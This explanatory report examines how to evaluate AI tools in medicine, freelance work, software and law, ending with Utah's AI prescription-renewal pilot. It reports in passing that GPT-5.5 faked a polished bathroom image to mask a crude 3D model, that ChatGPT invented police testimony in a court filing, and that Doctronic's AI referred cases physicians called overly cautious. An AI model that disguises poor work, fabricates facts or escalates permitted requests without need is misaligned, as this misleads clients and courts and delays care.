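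Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study of software that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team when a patient seems to be getting worse. The study found that using the software was associated with fewer inpatient deaths. This is weaker evidence than a result from a randomized trial because other changes at a hospital can also reduce deaths.

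### When a process measure is enough

If every AI tool needed a trial of 100,000 patients, clinics would rarely find out whether a tool helps patients. Agweyu and colleagues say it's still an open question which outcome a trial should use for a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care. epocrates suggests that future trials may need process measures or outcomes that combine several kinds of event. The Kenyan trial already used a combined outcome and was still too small.

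A study can reasonably measure a process instead of patients' health when earlier research has shown that the process helps patients. For example, strong evidence links treating dangerously high blood pressure to fewer strokes, so a study could count how many patients with the condition start treatment instead of waiting years to count strokes. Nobody has comparable evidence that more comprehensive clinical notes make people healthier, so higher scores for notes can't be used as a measure of better health.

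The measure should also record what the clinician did. A pharmacy record of the drug the patient received is better evidence than a rating of the written plan. In the Nigerian clinic study by Abaluck and colleagues, doctors who read the patients' records saw much more benefit than doctors who had met the patients, which shows how misleading written records can be.

A measure is also more useful if the tool can't improve the score without improving care. AI Consult prompts officers to add missing details, and raters then mark officers down for missing details. A measure that the tool doesn't influence, such as a laboratory result or another clinician's examination, avoids this problem.

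Serious harms still need a separate count, and a company that relies on a process measure should limit its claim to the process. If it finds that clinicians make fewer treatment errors, it can claim that, but not that patients recover more often.

Outcome measures can mislead too. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier to leave with a prescription, even one they didn't need. A tool that stopped unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere and look worse on this measure, even if it had improved their care.

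### The model is out of date by publication

OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the Oxford study of public chatbots by saying that current models were much better. Vendors can say the same of almost any trial. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but its results came out in June 2026, by which time OpenAI had much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

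The objection is a good reason not to judge current models by this trial, but it doesn't show that a newer model would have helped patients more. Physicians considered 92% of the red alerts safe and appropriate, yet officers fully followed only a fifth of them. Officers might trust a better model more if it gave fewer bad alerts, but it can't help much if they don't act on good advice. OpenAI wrote of the 2025 study that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor", so it would be hard for the company to argue now that the model was too weak.

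*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, while the version used in the MASAI trial did so for 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the newer version scored 44.5% this highly and the older one 45.0%. The upgrade made the software better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no better at flagging interval cancers. A vendor who advertised only the first result would overstate how much the upgrade helps.

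Enrollment in the Kenyan trial took 12 weeks and follow-up took another two, but the results weren't published until about 11 months later. Researchers could shorten that gap a lot by releasing their results before a journal accepts them. MASAI's researchers had less opportunity to save time, since they had to wait two years for the interval cancers to appear.

A company can also test an upgrade without repeating the trial. Penda's software has a "shadow mode", in which the model reviews real visits and records its advice without showing it to anyone. A new model could run this way alongside the old one, and physicians could judge the cases where the two disagree. If the new advice is at least as good and the software presents it to officers in the same way, the old trial remains useful evidence. If the company also changes how alerts appear or stops requiring officers to read them, it needs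 new evidence from clinics, because officers may respond differently.

Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the tool's advice and the patients' outcomes, with names removed, within a year of publication. Researchers will then be able to give the same notes to newer models and see whether the advice has improved, though not whether an officer would have followed it.

### What the reporting guidelines require

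Readers can judge whether a trial of an old version applies to a new one only if the trial report describes the old version properly. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for reports of randomized trials. Researchers who follow it state which version of the AI they used, how they selected its inputs and what happened when data were missing or poor. They also explain what skills users needed, how the output affected decisions, how they analyzed the system's errors and whether others can get access to the system.

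DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the smaller studies done before a large trial, when clinicians first use a system with real patients. It puts more weight on how people work with the system, including their training, how often they follow its advice and whether their performance changes with experience. It also says that studies should report safety problems and any changes made to the system during the study. Both guidelines concern what a report discloses, so a weak study can follow them completely.

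Agweyu and colleagues say they followed CONSORT-AI. They report the model's release and settings, and anyone can read the full instructions that Penda gave it. But their safety review of the tool's advice covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the tool gave a green tick to a mistake. The 2025 study provides some evidence on this, because the physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green.

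## Check whether finished work is accepted by courts and clients

Few studies outside medicine follow clients the way the Kenyan trial followed patients. But a buyer can ask whether a client, employer or court accepted the finished work, and what it cost to correct. A client who pays for a floor plan has judged the whole job, including faults that a test of separate skills would miss. Acceptance is still weaker evidence than a good outcome, because a client can accept a badly drafted contract and discover the problem years later.

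### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often AI agents, systems that use software and work through many steps alone, can complete real freelance projects. The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released it in October 2025. Its 240 projects, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), are mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. They cover fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis, and took professionals 28.9 hours on average.

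An agent gets the original brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three evaluators compare it with what the professional delivered. They decide whether the agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the majority says yes.

The evaluators had no money at stake and knew which version was the professional's. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success, so false successes are probably rare.

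In the first results, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were obvious. Evaluators found that 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. A typical fault was a video that ran 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Manus did better on cheaper projects, so its successes were worth only 1.2% of the total value.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the rates have risen quickly since then. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

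| Agent | Projects completed acceptably | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | 4 of 240 | 1.7% |
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (mid-2026) | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 38 | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval around 15.8% runs from about 11% to 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

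Part of the rise comes from a better setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in model fees, compared with the professionals' average price of about $630. Someone would also have to check which deliverables were acceptable.

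An AI judge can't yet reliably tell whether a client would accept finished work. The Center built one and calibrated it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 an acceptance rate of 17.9% instead of 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the difference. A buyer who hears that clients would accept 18% of an agent's work should therefore ask whether a person or an AI judged it.

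### Why paired comparisons looked so much better

Around the time RLI was released, the best model in OpenAI's GDPval test matched or beat professionals on 47.6% of tasks. The scoring rule doesn't explain the difference between that and RLI's 2.5%, because both figures count work at least as good as the professional's.

The kind of work explains much of the difference between results on GDPval and RLI. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing and web searches, while RLI includes far more design, video, audio and 3D modeling. Even on RLI, agents did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts. The Center found that success rates didn't fall on projects that took professionals longer, so project length isn't the main reason.

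One bad part can also ruin a project. Suppose a client needs all 15 parts of a project to be right, and an agent gets each part right 78% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete 0.78¹⁵, or 2.4%, of such projects. If it improves to 88% per part, it will complete 15%. These figures are invented, but they show how the automation rate could rise sixfold in under a year with a much smaller improvement in each skill.

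Whether the gap has narrowed depends on the measure. GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 39% of GDPval tasks and completed 1.7% of RLI projects, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed nearly four times as many projects, but its two scores are about 79 points apart, compared with about 37 for GPT-5. Fable 5's result suggests that performance on whole projects is starting to catch up, although the model still failed 84% of them.

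Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. RLI leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job.

### Acceptance needs a human baseline

Software projects keep unusually good records of acceptance, because someone has to approve each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them who had written the code.

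All the AI-written code changes in the main analysis had passed automated tests, but the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. To make this adjustment, METR also gave the reviewers human-written changes that the same projects had already accepted, and the reviewers approved only 68% of these. An AI system with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would therefore be doing half as well as the humans.

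METR doesn't claim to have found a fixed limit on ability. The AI had one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise after feedback, and the newest model in the study dates from late 2025.

Records from real projects also favor humans. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares AI and human fixes for slow software in the same projects. It reports that someone other than the fix's author approved 35% of the AI fixes and 53% of the human ones. Nearly all the approved fixes of both kinds went into the code.

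Some of that difference may reflect distrust of AI. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI changes without further explanation, even when the code had passed its tests. For reorganized code, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The questions about AI always came second, which may have exaggerated the effect. Blinded review is better for judging the work itself, but a company also needs the unblinded approval rate, because its customers will know they're getting AI work.

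### Measure the time instead of asking about it

Reviewing and correcting AI work takes time, and workers are poor judges of how much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI on each one. The recorded time included revisions made after another developer had reviewed the code.

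| | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterward | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (interval from 2% to 39% more) |

A vendor who had only surveyed these developers could have advertised a 20% saving. The health workers in Kano were also positive about their AI, although physicians found almost no reduction in errors.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

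METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

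Surveys can't settle the question either. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

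### Trials of people doing legal work

Legal researchers have also randomized access to AI, though mostly with students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools improved quality more. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that first retrieves relevant sources. The 127 participants were law students at Minnesota and Michigan. Each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client: two without AI and two with each tool, assigned at random (Michigan Law, 2025). LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports these results from the first version of the paper.

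| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four tasks that improved | 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time, on the five tasks that got faster | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Hallucinations (invented cases or facts) | 11 | 3 |

The students' work improved mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and neither tool improved the quality of a confidentiality agreement. A firm could therefore get better-presented memos faster without getting more accurate statements of the law. Students who used Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as wide as the observed 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. This is suggestive evidence that Vincent was less prone to them.

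A newer trial at Minnesota, posted in April 2026, tested whether early help from AI weakens students' own reasoning. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, about 100 students summarized the law from a set of materials, answered questions about it, applied it to a client's problem and revised the resulting memo. Half the students had AI for the first task, nobody had it for the middle two, and everybody had it for the revision.

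According to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%. Students who had used it also did better on later tasks without it. During the revision, weak memos tended to improve, but some of the strongest got worse.

That last result is a reason for caution about letting AI rewrite good work, but the trial can't show that AI caused the decline. Top marks are partly luck, like the best physician's score in the MAI-DxO test, so they tend to fall the next time even without AI, while low marks tend to rise. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change came from this effect. The trial also graded students' memos, and a practicing lawyer with a demanding client may use the tools quite differently.

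### Error rates in legal research tools

The best-known error rates for legal research tools are out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) tested products from May 2024. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, Westlaw's research assistant in 33% and Lexis+ AI in 17%. These rates include real cases that a tool misdescribed as well as cases that it made up.

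People still cite old hallucination rates as if they were current. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* put the rate for legal AI tools at 17% to 33%. Those figures were a fair reply to vendors who had claimed to eliminate hallucinations, but they are too old to use for choosing a product now.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for the tools on sale in late 2026. On Legal Research Bench in October, 45% of answers fell short, but that isn't a hallucination rate, because an answer can also fail by leaving something out. A firm that needs a current rate has to measure it itself. It could take a random sample of its own research requests, have a lawyer open every case cited in the answers, and separately count citations that don't exist, citations that don't support the point, and important cases that are missing.

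### What the court record counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number at 712 in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) reported more than 1,300 by April 2026. The legal AI vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on the list on October 12, including 1,492 from the United States.

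The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony, so the problem extends beyond invented citations.

These cases show that unchecked AI work reaches courts, but their number isn't an error rate. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list doesn't track all fake citations, let alone all filings that used AI. A case is listed only after somebody notices the mistake and a court writes about it, so the count can rise even while the tools improve.

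| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of those that a court catches and writes about | 10% | 20% |
| Cases on the list | 200 | 1,000 |

Dividing by all court cases, on the other hand, makes the error rate look too low. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* gives a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002%. As the article acknowledges, that rate counts only the mistakes that somebody caught, and it includes all the filings written without AI. More than 60% of the documented US cases involve people representing themselves, so they are a poor guide to how often lawyers make this mistake.

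Sanctions are an even narrower measure, because judges consider who was at fault. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge who found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over the same brief but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors.

The court record is more useful for estimating what a mistake can cost. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. If a tool saves a firm $600 of time per brief, and each brief with an invented citation costs it $39,000, the savings disappear when more than one brief in 65 reaches the court with such a citation. The client can lose even more, since the New York judge also imposed sanctions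 that ended the case.

### What a trial of an "AI lawyer" would need

None of this shows whether people with legal problems end up better off. Companies such as DoNotPay have marketed software as a "robot lawyer". Testing that claim properly would take a trial that follows clients' cases to the end.

For tenants facing eviction, the main result could be whether they still have their home six months later. Researchers should also record how much each side has to pay and any serious harm, such as losing by default after a missed deadline. They should check court files for everyone in the trial, including people who stop using the software, because those people may be the ones it failed.

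The clients in each group also have to be comparable. Suppose tenants with a strong defense keep their homes 80% of the time and other tenants 30%, regardless of who helps them. If 80% of an app's users have a strong defense, 70% of its users will keep their homes. If only 20% of the court's other tenants have a strong defense, 40% of those tenants will keep theirs. The app's users would then do better by 30 points even though the app helped no one. Researchers can avoid this by recording the facts of each case first and then randomly assigning people to the app or the comparison group. They should be assigned within each court so that one lenient judge doesn't favor a group.

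A study needs an untreated group to show that the software helps at all. People in this group should get whatever help they would otherwise have, such as a leaflet or a court help desk. If a free service can't take everyone, assigning places by lottery would create this group without turning away more people than usual. As METR's second trial showed, people who are used to AI may not be willing to give it up. Researchers probably can't stop tenants from asking ChatGPT, but they can record who does.

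To support a claim of professional-level performance, the trial needs a third group of tenants who are helped by human lawyers. The number of participants needed is manageable because losing a home is much more common in eviction cases than treatment failure was at Penda. If half of the tenants who get neither the software nor a lawyer keep their homes, a trial would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Showing that the software is at most 5 percentage points worse than lawyers who succeed 60% of the time would take about 1,500 people per group, before adjusting for tenants who share a judge or a lawyer.

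## Decide whether the evidence covers work without supervision

In most of the studies that tested AI with real patients, including those at Penda and the Swedish screening trial, a professional stayed in charge. A company that wants to remove the professional can't use those results to show how the system would do alone. Evidence that a system does very well alone doesn't show how it would do under supervision either, because it may do worse once a doctor can overrule it.

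### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly changes a share f of its correct answers. The share of final decisions that are right is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The reviewer helps only if (1 − a)c is larger than af. The table shows a hypothetical reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and makes 2% of its correct answers wrong.

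| AI alone | AI with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 93.2% |
| 96% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 97.5% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% |

If the AI is right 90% of the time, removing this reviewer raises the error rate from 6.8% to 10%. If it is right 99% of the time, removing the reviewer cuts the errors by more than half. A company that publishes only the combined figure for the AI and the reviewer therefore hasn't shown how the AI would perform alone.

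The formula counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. A doctor who delays ten safe prescriptions to ask for a blood test, and stops one that would have caused a bleed, has made more errors than they fixed but has probably still helped the patients overall.

### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

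The physicians barely benefited from using GPT-4, even though it outscored them on its own. But the researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4's solo attempts, while the physicians had no training in using it. The solo score also comes from only six cases, which is why its interval is so wide.

In the group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians described how they would manage the patients in five cases. This time GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points. The trial's interval for physicians with GPT-4 compared with GPT-4 alone runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better, so the physicians may have helped or hurt by several points. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*, a blog post about a later paper that reused these results, gives 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone.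 Its conclusion that the physicians contributed nothing is too strong.

How clinicians and AI work together also seems to matter. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a comparison pointing out where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either combined score.

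*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a BMJ journal, accepts that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on hard reasoning tasks, but adds that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. The study in Kano, which came closer to clinical practice, supports the idea that people are poor at filtering AI advice. But the advice was too mixed in quality to support letting the AI work with patients unsupervised.

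### The dispute over removing the doctor

In August 2026, Zeke Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla argued in *JAMA* that doctors should expect AI working alone to outperform doctors aided by AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* names five tasks at which generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians: drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The paper bases this on a review of research published since January 2024. According to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to handle some, "maybe many", of the workflows alone by 2030.

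They argue for removing the doctor because, when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person makes the result worse. Emanuel gave Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, where a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The bottom row of the table above shows the same effect. Evidence from outside medicine also supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to lower performance when the AI was better alone and raise it when the person was.

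The argument is sound if its premise is true, but nobody has shown that a system gets 99.9% of real cases right. Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely mainly on the AMIE study with actors and the Cedars-Sinai visits to show that AI can manage without a doctor's summary of the facts. But the actors had no symptoms, and physicians made the final decisions at Cedars-Sinai.

In their reply to critics, which Wachter published, they also point out how often doctors fail. US doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs that guidelines consider inappropriate for them. These figures are good reasons not to assume that a doctor's signature makes a decision safe, but they don't show that AI alone would do better with the same patients. Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare supervised AI to cars with automatic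 safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. But medical AI doesn't yet have a record like that of Waymo's cars, which have driven millions of miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, so researchers can count their crashes.

Robert Wachter, the physician they were answering, accepts much of this. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has selected the facts, that doctors sometimes get in the way, and that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases too. But he objects that doctors do much besides diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will still value that other work. He compares doctors to a doorman, whose other services a building might notice only after replacing him with an automatic door, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone.

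The American Medical Association (AMA) criticized the evidence itself. According to *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte told *Wired* that some of the studies are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some, including the Oxford trial, contradict the article's conclusion. Whyte is right that simulations can't establish what happens to patients, but a simulation can be blinded, as the AMIE study with actors was. He also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which may be true but doesn't address who diagnoses more accurately.

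Both sides have something to gain. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, and the AMA represents doctors. On the evidence so far, Emanuel and his co-authors have made a good case that doctors often fail to improve on good AI advice, but a much weaker case that AI can look after patients by itself. Testing the second claim requires a system that makes decisions itself, which Utah set out to allow.

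### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state waived its licensing rules for the pilot for 12 months, under a program that suspends particular laws so that companies can test AI.

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out how the software renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of a medicine they already take. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.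 The original list of 192 drugs included blood thinners and treatments for asthma, depression and high blood pressure.

Physician review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

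(Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. That differs from the contract, and from the state's April description of review soon after each prescription.)

Doctronic's proposal supported its request with a study of 500 telehealth urgent care visits. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the study, and no independent reviewers had checked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The study also tested urgent care rather than prescription renewal, which requires noticing what has changed since the drug was prescribed. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data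 on refills before the launch.

### What the agreement rates show

Utah published the first five months of results in May 2026. They mainly measure concordance, or how often the system and a professional reach the same decision. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, who thought this was appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious the rest. Here are the same percentages applied to 1,000 requests.

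| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
| AI passed the case on (280) | 193 | 87, finding it overly cautious |

Doctronic's AI and the physicians agreed on 848 of the 1,000 cases. Agreement can be high just because most requests are fine, so a useful comparison is a system that renews everything. If the physicians would have approved the 87 cases where they called the AI overly cautious, that system would have matched them on 742. Doctronic's AI does noticeably better, so it is identifying at least some of the cases that need a doctor.

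The data also include a higher agreement rate, 97%, but the procedure that produced it could only raise the rate. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either of them approved it. Cases that the first physician had approved didn't get a second review.

The gap between 91% and 97% only partly fits Fierce Healthcare's explanation that some disagreement between reviewers is to be expected. If the first physicians' doubts had been random, the second physicians should have approved about 91% of the doubtful cases, the same share as of cases in general, but they approved about two-thirds. Many of the doubts were therefore probably about something real. In about 3% of recommended renewals, neither physician was satisfied with the information the AI had collected. A doctor can hold those renewals back in phase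 one, but they would go straight to the pharmacy in phases two and three.

Some of those patients would have been fine, since a request for a lab result doesn't mean the drug was dangerous. In its report on the first three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk".

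### Why agreement isn't safety

The biggest problem is that the physician judges the renewal from the information the AI collected. Suppose a man on a blood thinner has had black stools for a week, a sign of internal bleeding, and doesn't mention it because he blames his iron tablets. If the AI doesn't ask, its summary contains no warning. The physician reads the summary and agrees with the AI, and the case counts as a success. The Kano study raised the same concern about judging care from written records.

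The state's own analysis supports this concern. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compares the prescription database, which lists what pharmacies dispensed, with a full medical record, which may include kidney tests, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor stopped the drug. It concludes that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

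The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended. People tend to accept a recommendation they see before making their own decision, which is known as automation bias. Physicians from outside the company who made their own decisions before seeing the AI's would be a much better check.

The first 250 patients, spread evenly over 192 drugs, would average 1.3 per drug. Most will take one of a few common drugs, so phase one may include no patients for many of the others. An overall agreement rate of 91% or 97% can't show whether the AI is safe with the few drugs most likely to cause serious harm.

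Finally, the results may not describe the system for long. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that physicians have found it overly cautious. That could help patients who would otherwise wait for a doctor. But a system that approves more requests will probably also approve more requests that it shouldn't, so the 91% would no longer apply and the review should start again. The state seems aware of this risk, since it welcomes overcaution in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and says the office isn't in a hurry to reduce it.

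### The objections and the state's answer

In April, Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of the board's 14 members. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. The letter said that every refill needs a new assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Inquirer that when he sees patients after six months, their situation has often changed.

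The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because the AI wasn't yet acting alone, but it doesn't address the worry about phases two and three, when a physician will no longer approve every renewal.

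The American College of Physicians (2026) objected to those phases. In a June letter to the board, it wrote that concordance rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for some groups of patients. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until that evidence is available.

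A fair test would compare the AI with what patients get now, including those who can't get a renewal, and the state's best argument rests on this comparison. In its May memo, the state notes that a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. Patients who can't get a renewal may also stop taking their medicine, which the state, citing an estimate, says contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But the pilot has no group receiving current care for comparison, and in its report on the first three months, the state says there was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

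The memo is less convincing when it says the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. It later proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should have current lab results on file, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. These sensible rules show that the list included drugs for which the missing information matters. The memo also recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which has since come off the list. It concedes that the real-world safety of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence".

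Independent review has been slow. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) criticized the state in March for having no plans for it. The state has since started a third-party evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, State of Utah's slides for the medical board, but no results seem to be public yet. According to the same slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is more useful than a bare percentage, but it doesn't show what happened to patients.

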